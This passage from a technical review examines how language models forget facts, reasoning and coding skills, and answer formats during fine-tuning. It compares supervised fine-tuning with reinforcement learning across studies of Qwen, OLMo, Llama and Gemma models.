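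General scores and factual recall can also move in opposite directions. When Öncel and colleagues raised the learning rate for Gemma 3 1B to 0.0003, ten times the best rate for news questions, its accuracy on older multiple-choice news questions fell from 0.38 to 0.33, while its average on the thirteen general tests rose from 0.46 to 0.52.

Facts that OLMo 2 7B learned in continued pretraining at least partly survived post-training. The updated model was about 6 points more accurate than the original on news from after the cutoff, and it was still about 4 points more accurate after both models had gone through the same SFT and DPO.

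### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning can make a model forget facts it knew well, even when the training data never contradict them. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* counts a wrong answer as forgetting if the model previously answered the same question correctly. The researchers asked the model questions about people, places and works, repeating each one with different example prompts. They classed a fact as known if the model always answered correctly, and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the training data.

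In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on these held-out facts first rose to 93%, as the model learned the short-answer format. It then fell to 78% while the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. In a control run with only known facts in the training data, accuracy ended at 96%, so the loss came from learning new facts rather than from learning to answer questions. Half of the training data in the first run consisted of known facts, but training on them did not protect the held-out ones.

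Two changes to the method prevented most of the forgetting. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, preserved 93% of the held-out facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. Self-distillation penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from those of a copy saved after the first pass. This reduced the loss of held-out facts to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well as before.

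Ordinary instruction data did less harm. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction set, the same model's accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. The final accuracy was 7.4 points below the highest in any run, so the size of the loss depends on the baseline.

To find out which new facts do the damage, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. With a million new facts, the name-like places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the random identifiers by at most 4. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a simple shortage of storage space can't explain the difference. With 10,000 facts and graded mixtures of the two kinds of name, forgetting rose in step with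 similarity:

| Share of the name that looks real | Similarity to real cities inside the original model | Accuracy lost on known facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Low | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| High | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| All | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The proposed explanation is an associative memory, a store that links a key (the model's internal representation of a subject) to an answer. Writing "Bergadena is in Greece" pushes every other key towards "Greece" in proportion to its overlap with the key for Bergadena. Milan has a similar key and moves a lot. Over many new facts, the chance of forgetting an old one falls as this ratio rises:

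*m* / (*η* × √(*S*/*D*))

Here *m* is the old fact's margin, its lead over the strongest rival answer before fine-tuning, *η* is the learning rate and *D* is the number of dimensions of a key. *S* is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones. If the average squared overlap stays the same, a thousand times as many new facts make *S* a thousand times larger and the typical disturbance about 32 times larger. The formula predicts which facts are most at risk, but not the exact loss. It doesn't show whether the old association is gone or still present but outweighed.

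Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, found similar interference between facts learned at the same time. They gave invented names to 1,000 real concepts and trained models on each test concept together with 100 others. Qwen 3 4B gave the right answers an average probability of 0.81 when the other concepts were most similar to the test concept, and 0.88 when they were least similar.

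### New facts written in one after another

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen 3 models, one after another into the same weights. One fact was that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some questions tested recall of a fact, and others required the model to use it, for example to work out that a zorvathine vessel would melt if it held liquid nitrogen. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the exact conclusion the question asked for.

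The researchers compared training data that repeated the same statement in two fixed formats with data that used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, consequences and contrasts with common knowledge. With repeated statements for every fact, the 4-billion-parameter model correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first nineteen facts after training on the twentieth. With varied examples for every fact, it correctly answered 46%. On a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

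Training on varied examples of a fact might make that fact last longer, or it might do less damage to other facts. To separate these possibilities, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten more, and independently changed how varied the examples were for the first fact and for the later ten. They repeated this with 24 different first facts. The table shows accuracy on the first fact at the end of training.

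| Data for the first fact | Ten later facts with repeated statements | Ten later facts with varied examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy by 37.6 points on average. Varied examples for the first fact had no clear effect (−2.4 points, 95% confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1). How long a new fact lasted depended on what the model learned next. Yao and colleagues likewise found no sign that learning a concept strongly protects it. The concepts their models learned most strongly also lost the most in later training, though this is partly expected because they had more to lose.

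The cause may be the size of the updates rather than the variety of the examples. Training 24 times on one sentence changes the weights more than training on 24 different examples, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this difference. They did test whether the updates interfered with each other because they changed the weights in similar directions. A penalty that made the directions more distinct reduced their overlap, which was already tiny, by more than half, but accuracy on the harder questions rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%.

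Even the better method damaged the model in other ways. After the model was trained on twenty facts with varied examples, its score on 100 unrelated questions about mathematics, exam subjects and formatting had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%. When the prompt supplied the invented fact, the model still answered 77% of the harder questions correctly, so most of its errors on earlier facts came from failing to retrieve them.

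The forgotten facts had left traces. With repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In these cases, the fact's statement kept a median of 69% of its original gain in log-probability, so it was still much more probable than before the model learned it. Of the wrong answers, 69% contained material from a fact written in later. The retained log-probability is weaker evidence that a fact survives than a recovered answer is. The model had trained on nearly the same sentence, so it might retain the wording without being able to use the fact, and some of the gain may come from a general familiarity with statements of this form.

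### Collapse, recovery and erosion

A single measurement after fine-tuning can't show whether a fact is gone or will come back. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), some facts came back as the model continued to train on the same new facts, with no special prompt and no further training on old examples.

The researchers trained a small transformer language model on facts about 4,000 invented people with six attributes each. They split the possible answers for each attribute in half. People in group A had answers only from the first half, and people in group B only from the second. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half.

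In a version of the model with all the usual layers, recall of group A collapsed to 53% by step 30, before the model had learned most of the new facts. It recovered to 93% as the model learned them, then slowly eroded to 75%. Recall of group B, which shared its answers with the new people, barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined steadily to 94% after 1,000 steps, without a collapse. Palit and colleagues call this steady decline the catastrophic kind of forgetting because it doesn't reverse, but over this period it was much smaller than the collapse.

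A much simpler associative memory shows the same three phases. Each fact *i* has a key

*k*ᵢ = √α × *μ* + √(1 − α) × *e*ᵢ

All facts share the vector *μ*, and each fact has its own random vector *e*ᵢ. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. Real facts overlap too, since questions such as "Where was X born?" differ only in the name. A first layer of weights turns the key into a hidden state *h*, a normalisation step rescales *h* to a fixed length, and a second layer turns the result into a score for each answer.

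Training on a new fact changes the first layer, and this also moves the hidden states of old facts. The movement of an old state is

rate of change of *h*(old) = −average over new facts of [*k*(new) · *k*(old)] × *δ*(new)

Here *δ*(new) is the error of a new fact, the direction in which its hidden state would have to move to make the prediction worse. The product *k*(new) · *k*(old) measures the overlap of two keys. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so the individual parts contribute almost nothing, and the overlap is close to α for every pair. This leaves

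rate of change of *h*(old) ≈ −α × average *δ*(new)

Nothing on the right depends on the particular old fact, so all the old states move together in a common shift. At first, the new facts all have the same kind of error, because the model spreads its predictions over both halves and every correct answer is in the second. The shift therefore makes second-half answers more likely for every question, including questions about group A. It is also fast, because the shared part of the errors acts on each state with weight α, while a new fact's own error acts on its own state with weight 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of new facts. In the simulation, α = 0.5 and *n* = 128, so the shared weight is 64 times larger. The collapse therefore comes before the model has learned the new facts.

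At the lowest point, the simple model recalled only 17% of group A, but for 93% of the facts the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half. The new answers had moved above the old ones, but the order of the old answers relative to each other had mostly stayed the same.

Normalisation causes further training to reverse the shift. Suppose the part of a hidden state that identifies its fact has length 3, and the shift adds a perpendicular part of length 4. The total length is now 5, so after rescaling, the identifying part is 60% of the size it would be without the shift. Early in training, this shrinking reduces the error on the new facts, because their identifying parts still point to wrong answers. Once those parts point to the right answers, the shrinking increases the error, so further training removes the shift. The old facts have the same shift, so they recover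 too.

The corresponding equation is

rate of change of *s* = α√*D* × σ(σ*g* − *sm*) / (*s*² + σ²)^(3/2)

where *s* is the length of the shift, σ the length of the identifying part and *D* the number of dimensions. The shared margin *g* measures how far the shift direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. The individual margin *m* measures the same for the identifying parts. At the start *m* is negative, so −*sm* is positive and the shift grows. When *m* turns positive, the term changes sign and pulls the shift back towards σ*g*/*m*, which is small because *g* has fallen almost to zero by then. Without normalisation, the equation is just α*g*. It contains no term that could reverse the shift, and in the simulations the old facts never came back.

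Erosion comes instead from the small overlaps between individual keys, which the approximation ignores. These overlaps move each old state in its own direction. No term counteracts these movements, so they accumulate for as long as the new facts produce errors. When the simple model got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer from the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer from a random new fact. This is the same kind of interference as that between Bergadena and Milan.

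Old facts therefore erode steadily, with little or no collapse, when the new answers are spread over the whole range, when the old facts have the same answers as the new ones, or when the keys have little in common. In the first case the old states still move together, but the push towards one half of the answers is only a tenth as strong.

Blocking the common shift at every training step prevented the collapse in the simple model but did not preserve more facts in the long run. After 5,000 steps, the model recalled 45% of group A, compared with 51% without the intervention. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest accuracy on the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%.

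In the transformer, subtracting the average change in the old facts' answer scores raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%, so this shared shift was necessary for the collapse there as well. The timing of the lowest point tracked the learning of the new facts rather than the number of steps. In a version without feedforward layers, changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. The forgetting rate per step can therefore be strongly positive, negative or slightly positive in the same run, depending on when one measures it.

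### The same test in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, which had learned its facts from real text. The old facts were 422 statements about subjects such as manufacturers, headquarters and citizenship, and the model completed 87% of them correctly before fine-tuning. In one run, the new facts were statements concerning 250 invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. In another, they were the manufacturers of real but little-known products. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

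The table shows recall in per cent. To make the edited model, the researchers removed the largest component of the change in each weight matrix, which should contain most of the common shift.

| New facts | Step | Old facts | Old facts, edited model | New facts | New facts, edited model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
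| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

With invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then eroded. With real products, recall only declined, even after the model had learned every new fact. The researchers think this is because a product's name hints at its maker, as a car model's name hints at the carmaker, so the shift keeps helping the model choose among the new answers and training never removes it. An invented person's name offers no such hint. The difference fits the theory, but the two sets of facts differ in other ways too, and the test covers only one small model.

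The edit is the stronger evidence that many old facts were still stored. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also reduced recall of new facts, but it did more than undo some of the training. The edited model recalled 66% of the new product facts and 79% of the old ones. When the model knew 66% of the new facts during ordinary training, it recalled only 72% of the old ones. The apparent steady loss of old facts in the product run was therefore largely a shift that had never reversed.

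### Which facts persist

Two studies, by Palit and colleagues and by Öncel and colleagues, trained OLMo 2 1B further. Training on facts about invented people cut its recall of old facts from 87% to 28% in 80 steps, or about 2.6 million tokens. Training on six billion tokens of web text, more than 2,000 times as many, lowered its MMLU score only from 0.43 to 0.40, even at a higher learning rate. The amount of later training is a poor guide to how long facts last unless one also knows what the new data contain. Web text has varied answers and repeats many old facts, while training on the invented biographies pushed every answer towards a small set of new ones.

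The tests differ as well. In the experiment with invented people, the right answer had to score higher than every other token in the model's vocabulary. A multiple-choice question offers only a few options, which may not include the new answers that have displaced the old ones. When ordinary recall was at its lowest in the small transformer with all the usual layers, 97% of the old facts still had the right answer ranked first within their own half. A multiple-choice test could therefore miss such a collapse in recall. Stable MMLU scores are good evidence that the model still stores the knowledge, but weaker evidence that it will state it when asked an open question.

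The range of new answers may also explain why training on a million places with random identifiers did so little harm, while training on 250 invented people caused a collapse. The places were all in real countries, which were also the answers to the old questions, so a common shift had no separate set of new answers to favour.

There is little direct evidence on whether facts that appeared often in pretraining last longest. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that how often an entity had appeared in pretraining was the best predictor of whether a model acquired or retained updated facts about it. Models hardly learned updates about rare entities. They learned some updates about common ones, but recall usually rose for a few passes through the data and then fell. In a 100-pass run with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, recall peaked between the third and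 fifth pass and then collapsed, although the model kept getting better at predicting the text.

A model's memory of text it sees only once fades as pretraining continues. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) inserted documents once at different points in the training of an OLMo 2 model and tracked how well the model's predictions revealed that it had been trained on them. By the end of training, 21% to 82% of the peak signal remained, and it was weakest for the documents followed by the most training. The learning rate also changed during the run, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the amount of later training. Evidence that a model was trained on a document also doesn't show that it can use the facts in it.

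Widely repeated facts generally persist when later training uses varied text that brings many of them up again. Many facts also remain stored in a model after training on a run of new and unusual answers has stopped it from producing them. But models forget facts about subjects that closely resemble those in the later training, even if they knew the facts perfectly before. Whether a fact learned from a few dozen examples persists depends mainly on the next few things the model learns.

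## How long do reasoning, coding and language skills last?

How long a skill lasts varies by skill and by model. In CapTrack, Qwen and Llama lost more of their ability to answer in other languages than of their ability to reason, while Gemma showed the reverse. Loss can also vary within a skill, as when Gemma 3 27B lost more of its grammar in Hebrew than in English. What the model learns next matters too, as does the training method. SFT usually damages old skills more than RL does.

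### Four skills learned in a row

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked several skills while training the pretrained Qwen 3 8B in four stages to work as an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps. The mathematics stage used RL on 17,000 competition problems. In the search stage, the model learned to query a search engine and answer from the Wikipedia passages it returned. In the e-commerce stage, it served simulated customers of an online shop, with up to fifteen tools and a set of shop rules. Both of these stages began with SFT, which taught the format for calling tools, and continued with RL. The last stage used RL to reward the model for following instructions that a program can check.

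The table shows scores in per cent after each stage. The last row is for a separate model that went straight from pretraining to the instruction stage.

| After | Mathematics | Search | E-commerce | Instructions | Exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 6.46 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 | 65.1 |
| Mathematics (RL) | 25.83 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 | 79.0 |
| Search (SFT, then RL) | 23.33 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 | 79.2 |
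| E-commerce (SFT, then RL) | 6.04 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 67.3 |
| Instructions (RL) | 10.21 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 | 79.5 |
| Instructions only | 0.00 | 26.4 | 4.6 | 86.2 | 80.2 |

E-commerce training returned the mathematics score to its level before any post-training and cut the search score by two thirds. The earlier search stage, which also combined SFT and RL, had lowered the mathematics score by only 2.5 points. The e-commerce score then fell by just 4.4 points, and Wang and colleagues call e-commerce the most durable of the three skills. But only one stage followed e-commerce training, and that stage used no SFT. Because the experiment used one model and one order of stages, it can't show whether the skill itself is durable or lasted because of its place in the sequence.

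Some skills partly recovered in the last stage, even though it rewarded only the form of answers, not successful searches or correct solutions. The search score rose from 14.6% to 33.5%, which suggests that much of the search skill had been hidden in the weights rather than erased.

The model in the last row weakens this argument. It had no search training, but the instruction stage still raised its search score from 13.3% to 26.4%. An effect of that size would account for about 13 of the 19 points that the other model recovered. The search stage also left no visible benefit on two further groups of search questions, where the model with all four stages scored 44.9% and 25.0% and the model with only the instruction stage scored 45.1% and 25.3%.

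The recovery in mathematics is smaller but harder to explain away. Instruction training alone lowered the pretrained model's score from 6.5% to zero, but it raised the score of the model with the earlier stages from 6.0% to 10.2%. That is 20 more correct answers out of 480, from 16 attempts at each of 30 problems. The score on exam questions from a cleaned-up version of MMLU fell by 12 points in the e-commerce stage and then recovered fully, although the last stage did not reward correct facts, so the model evidently still had those facts when its score was lowest.

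Another measurement suggests how a skill can collapse while the model changes little. Wang and colleagues took maths solutions that the model had written after its first training stage and had each later version predict every token from the ones before it. The top prediction matched the original token at 98.6% of positions after the search stage and at 98.1% after the e-commerce stage, although the maths score had by then fallen by three quarters. A solution ran to about 11,600 tokens, so the drop amounts to about 55 more mismatches per solution, and one wrong step can spoil a derivation. Two thirds of these mismatches came where the original model had been unsure. However, most tokens in a derivation follow from the lines above, so a model without the skill might predict many of them too. Wang and colleagues did not run the pretrained model for comparison.

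Nearly all of the changes in these predictions came during SFT rather than the RL that followed. SFT also typically moved the weights three to seven times as far as RL did.

Retraining can fully restore a lost skill but weaken a newer one. In one test, the e-commerce model practised searching while the earlier search model supplied a target for every token. Its search score rose from 14.6% to 48.4%, above the earlier model's 45.2%, but its e-commerce score fell from 34.0% to 15.8%. Wang and colleagues describe the e-commerce skill as largely preserved, which seems inconsistent with a drop of more than half.

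### Solutions that come and go

A model can also lose solutions while it is training on the very skill they require. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, call this temporal forgetting. They trained three Qwen 2.5 models on 4,000 maths problems, either with RL or with SFT on correct solutions from a larger model, and saved eight checkpoints, copies of the model at different points in the run. Their measure is

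temporal forgetting = share of problems that at least one checkpoint solved − share that the last checkpoint solved

After RL, Qwen 2.5 7B solved 73.8% of a set of 500 maths problems, but at least one of its checkpoints had solved 89.6%. The difference, 15.8% of all the problems, makes up 60% of those the final model got wrong. Across models and tests, temporal forgetting ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%. (The paper's abstract calls these shares of the final errors, but by the definition they are shares of all problems.)

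The upper end of the range could be mostly due to lucky guesses. It comes from GPQA, a science test with four options per question. A model that guessed at random at all eight checkpoints would score 65% for temporal forgetting, more than any of the trained models. The maths questions are open-ended, so guessing matters much less. Temporal forgetting on the two main maths tests ranges from 6.4% to 29.8%.

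Unstable answers can also look like forgetting on these tests, because each checkpoint answered each problem only once. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem at every checkpoint, the problem will count as forgotten about half the time, even though the model's ability never changed.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the checkpoints differed only by luck. They either gave the last checkpoint 64 attempts at each problem or divided the 64 attempts among all eight checkpoints. If only luck were involved, both methods should solve about the same number of problems. Dividing the attempts solved over 19 percentage points more of the problems from one competition, 13 more from another and 4 more from a third. So some solutions had become rare in the final model, though it may still have been able to produce them.

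A model's average score can rise even as it stops solving some problems it used to solve. OpenR1-Qwen-7B, a publicly available reasoning model, solved 56.6% of a set of olympiad problems, compared with 42.5% for the model it started from. Problems that only the new model solved made up 23.3% of the set, and problems that only the starting model solved made up 9.2%. The average also depends on exactly when training stopped, so a small drop between two checkpoints is weak evidence that a skill has declined.

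### Why SFT usually costs more than RL

In *Retaining by Doing*, SFT lowered models' scores on old tasks by many points, while RL barely lowered them. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on one of three tasks (following instructions, exam questions, or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target). They measured the average drop in score across the other two tasks, a set of maths problems, and two sets of safety prompts. SFT used answers written by the larger Llama 3.3 70B, filtered to keep only the correct ones, and RL used the GRPO algorithm.

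The table shows the results in percentage points for the two larger models. A negative loss is an improvement.

| New task | Method | Llama 3.1 8B, gain | Llama 3.1 8B, loss on old tasks | Qwen 2.5 7B, gain | Qwen 2.5 7B, loss on old tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| Instructions | RL | 18.4 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Exam questions | SFT | 11.1 | 38.5 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
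| Exam questions | RL | 14.6 | −0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Countdown | SFT | 25.5 | 36.4 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| Countdown | RL | 60.4 | −0.5 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The main explanation is that RL is on-policy, meaning that it trains on answers the model has just produced, which were already fairly likely. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly by one method 30% of the time, and correctly by another method 10% of the time. Rewarding every correct answer pushes the model towards using the first method 75% of the time and the second 25%. SFT on a textbook that always uses the second method pushes the model towards using it 100% of the time. The model always answers correctly at both end points, but the KL divergence from the original model is 0.92 for the mixture and 2.30 for the textbook method.

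Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that are always correct, the one with the original proportions is the closest to the original model. They also show that, under certain mathematical conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct solution the model can represent. SFT goes wherever its examples lead. (The proof uses the divergence of the new model from the old one. The best predictor of forgetting in their experiments is the divergence in the other direction, but in their small image network the two did almost equally well.)

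One study trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with dozens of combinations of settings. It then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and on old ones. Scores on the old tasks stayed nearly level as the model learned with RL but fell with SFT. They fell most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with sharp losses.

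The image network allowed a more direct test of the cause. It was trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right kind counted as a correct answer. SFT on arbitrarily chosen correct labels made the network forget more of its old task, classifying pictures of clothes, than RL did. The researchers then worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's original answers. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL, so forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns, and RL is one way to find one close to the original.

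Both groups checked whether other differences between GRPO and SFT explain the gap. Unlike SFT, GRPO also learns from wrong answers, by making them less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues found that an RL method that learns only from correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that used both right and wrong answers behaved like SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference, except when Llama was trained on instructions.

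### Why the answers must be fresh

Training a model on its own answers doesn't prevent forgetting if those answers are out of date. In *Retaining by Doing*, Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points on the old tasks after SFT on exam questions with correct answers it had written before training began, compared with 28.9 points when the answers came from the larger model. When Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT did as well on the new task as before, with little or no more forgetting than RL.

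A simulation in the same paper suggests when the advantage of RL should disappear. It relies on the fact that the KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = sum over all answers of *P* × log(*P*/*Q*)

SFT minimises KL(target ‖ model), and RL with a penalty for diverging from the original model minimises KL(model ‖ target). One would expect SFT to preserve skills better, because its objective penalises the model for missing any part of the target, while RL's objective lets the model concentrate on one part and drop the rest.

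The researchers represented old knowledge and the new task as two bell curves. When the model was a single bell curve, RL forgot more than SFT, as expected. After its overlap with the new task had risen by 0.9, the model had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old curve under RL and 0.64 under SFT. But a language model can do many different things, so they also tried a model made of two curves. RL then moved the spare curve to the new task and left the other almost unchanged, while under SFT the model lost 0.12 of the old overlap. When they placed the new task further from the spare curve, RL began to cause forgetting too. On this account, RL preserves old knowledge as long as the model can already do something close to the new task.

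Jigsaw puzzles are a hard test of that condition. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen 2.5 VL, a model that handles images and text, to reassemble pictures cut into nine shuffled pieces. Neither version could solve any of the puzzles before this training. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter version. The old skill is finding an object in a picture from a description, on which this version originally scored 88.8%.

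| Training | Steps | Puzzles solved | Old skill afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL | 27,360 | 66% | 88.4% |
| SFT on bare answers | 200 | 53% | 6.1% |
| SFT on reasoning written by GPT-4o | 4,100 | 70% | 74.2% |
| SFT on correct answers collected during RL | 2,670 | 70% | 84.6% |

RL took over a hundred times as many steps as SFT on bare answers but did almost no damage to the old skill. SFT on answers from the RL run kept most of that skill and learned about ten times faster than RL. This again suggests that the data matter more than the algorithm.

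But SFT probably lowered scores partly by changing the form of the answers. Zhang and colleagues note that losses were worst on tasks whose answers look like puzzle solutions. In the 7-billion-parameter version, SFT on bare answers lowered the score on one multiple-choice test from 62.8% to zero, which is worse than random guessing. *Retaining by Doing* has a similar case. After SFT on Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B went from winning 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 in ordinary conversation to winning none, whereas a model that had only lost some knowledge or skill should still win sometimes.

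### How far the difference holds

Some of these comparisons may be unfair to SFT. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) points to studies that used a fixed recipe for SFT or chose its learning rate only by performance on the new task. It also cites evidence that a lower rate can reduce forgetting with similar results on the new task. The jigsaw experiment is open to this criticism because its SFT runs used ten times the learning rate of its RL runs. *Retaining by Doing* tried a lower rate for SFT on the model's own answers. The model forgot less but no longer did as well on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the best results from many settings. The learning rate probably explains part of the gap, but I doubt it explains all of it.

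Harmon and colleagues saw no such gap between SFT and RL among released models, but developers who check general benchmarks before a release tend to discard SFT runs that badly lower the scores, which may hide a gap. Temporal forgetting also sometimes differs little between the two methods. On the two main maths tests, it averaged 17% with RL and 16% with SFT for Qwen 2.5 7B, although it was about five points higher with SFT for the other two models.

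RL does not protect every ability either. Phan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 VL by RL on reasoning problems alone, without a penalty for diverging from the original model. Its score for marking out objects in images fell from 65.1 to 57.6, though seven of the nine benchmarks improved. Mixing in general data kept the object-marking score at 64.8 or higher. Vision-R1 7B, a publicly available reasoning model, scored only 47.3 on the same test, but it also scored zero on questions about diagrams, which suggests that the scorer could not parse its answers.

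Longer RL may do more harm. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) trained models by RL on code, mathematics or common-sense questions and tested them on the other two subjects. Their graph, the only evidence they give for this, shows that accuracy on those two began to fall quickly once the models' written reasoning passed its greatest length, and kept falling with further training. By contrast, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further RL on DeepSeek's small reasoning models had a negligible effect on instruction following.

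Most of these experiments tested some facts as well as skills. Only *Retaining by Doing* tested refusals, and it averaged those results with all its others, so its figures do not show how well refusals held up. Shenfeld and colleagues tested facts, common sense, code and instruction following, but no refusals or other values. *ACLArena* and the two studies of image models include exam questions but no test of values. The evidence that RL preserves old abilities therefore comes mainly from tests of facts and skills, and it does little to show which of the two lasts longer.

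Skills that a model has learned by RL may be easy to lose. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, used RL or SFT to train models to reason, then undid a random half of the changes to the weights. The average score fell from 35.5% to 29.9% after RL, but only from 29.3% to 28.4% after SFT. SFT had changed the weights much more than RL had. The researchers suspect that later SFT overwrites the small changes that RL-trained skills depend on, and add that the reverse might happen if RL made the larger changes.

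The size of the changes is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence did in Shenfeld and colleagues' image network. But Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that KL divergence did not fully predict forgetting in Qwen 2.5 3B, where SFT disrupted more of the internal circuits behind old abilities than RL did. In *ACLArena*, the model had learned mathematics by RL alone. That skill survived the search stage almost intact but collapsed in the e-commerce stage, even though both stages began with SFT.

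## How quickly do format and style change, and how much apparent forgetting is only that?

Fine-tuning can replace a model's way of answering within a few hundred update steps, often before the model has learned much of the new task. Most tests measure ability by what the model writes, so a new way of answering can look like lost knowledge or skill. The multiple-choice score of zero in the jigsaw experiment was an extreme case.

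### Why form changes first

Training examples often have little in common except their form. Thousands of legal questions have different answers, which push the weights in different directions, but if every answer is one short paragraph, every example pushes the model towards short paragraphs. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, measured this shared effect. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a pretrained Google model with 13 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to answer only "True" or "False". For comparison, they shuffled the labels, which keeps the form of the answers but breaks their connection to the questions. At the start of training, the gradient (the direction in which a training step moves the weights) was almost the same for the real and the shuffled labels, with a cosine similarity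 of about 1, so the model was learning mostly form. By step 400 the similarity had dropped to about 0.2.

The model lost its old answer formats over the same few hundred steps. After 300 steps, 90% of its answers to general-knowledge questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its answers to requests for a German translation were too. It also answered "True" when asked for a summary of a news report on a motor race. Each prompt included a worked example of the right kind of answer, but this made no difference.

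Learning the new task did not require this loss. In a second method, Wang and colleagues first trained only a few extra input vectors, which learned most of the new format, and then trained the model itself with those vectors attached. After they removed the vectors, the model retained much more of its ability on other tasks, and it wrote better summaries than it had before fine-tuning.

A model also needs very few examples to pick up a new format or style. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that this holds for format and style but not for skill. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on mathematics and multi-step questions, then sorted the mistakes.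 Style and format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training sets of 7,500 and 2,700 examples.

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026), eight SFT examples before RL were enough to nearly double a model's score on school mathematics. The model was the pretrained OLMo 2 1B, and a problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. It solved 35.0% of the problems after RL alone and 69.3% when the eight three-line examples came first, even though every example was a sum with a wrong answer, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Such examples can teach a model where to write its reasoning and where to put the result, but not how to add. Eight examples with correct sums led to 60.9%, and thousands of full, correct solutions to 60.7%. The differences among the three SFT results may be partly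 chance, but all of them are far above 35%.

These experiments measure how fast a model learns a new form, which may differ from how fast it loses the old one, because a model could in principle keep both and use each when it is appropriate. The mT5 results suggest that training on a single narrow format doesn't teach a model to do this.

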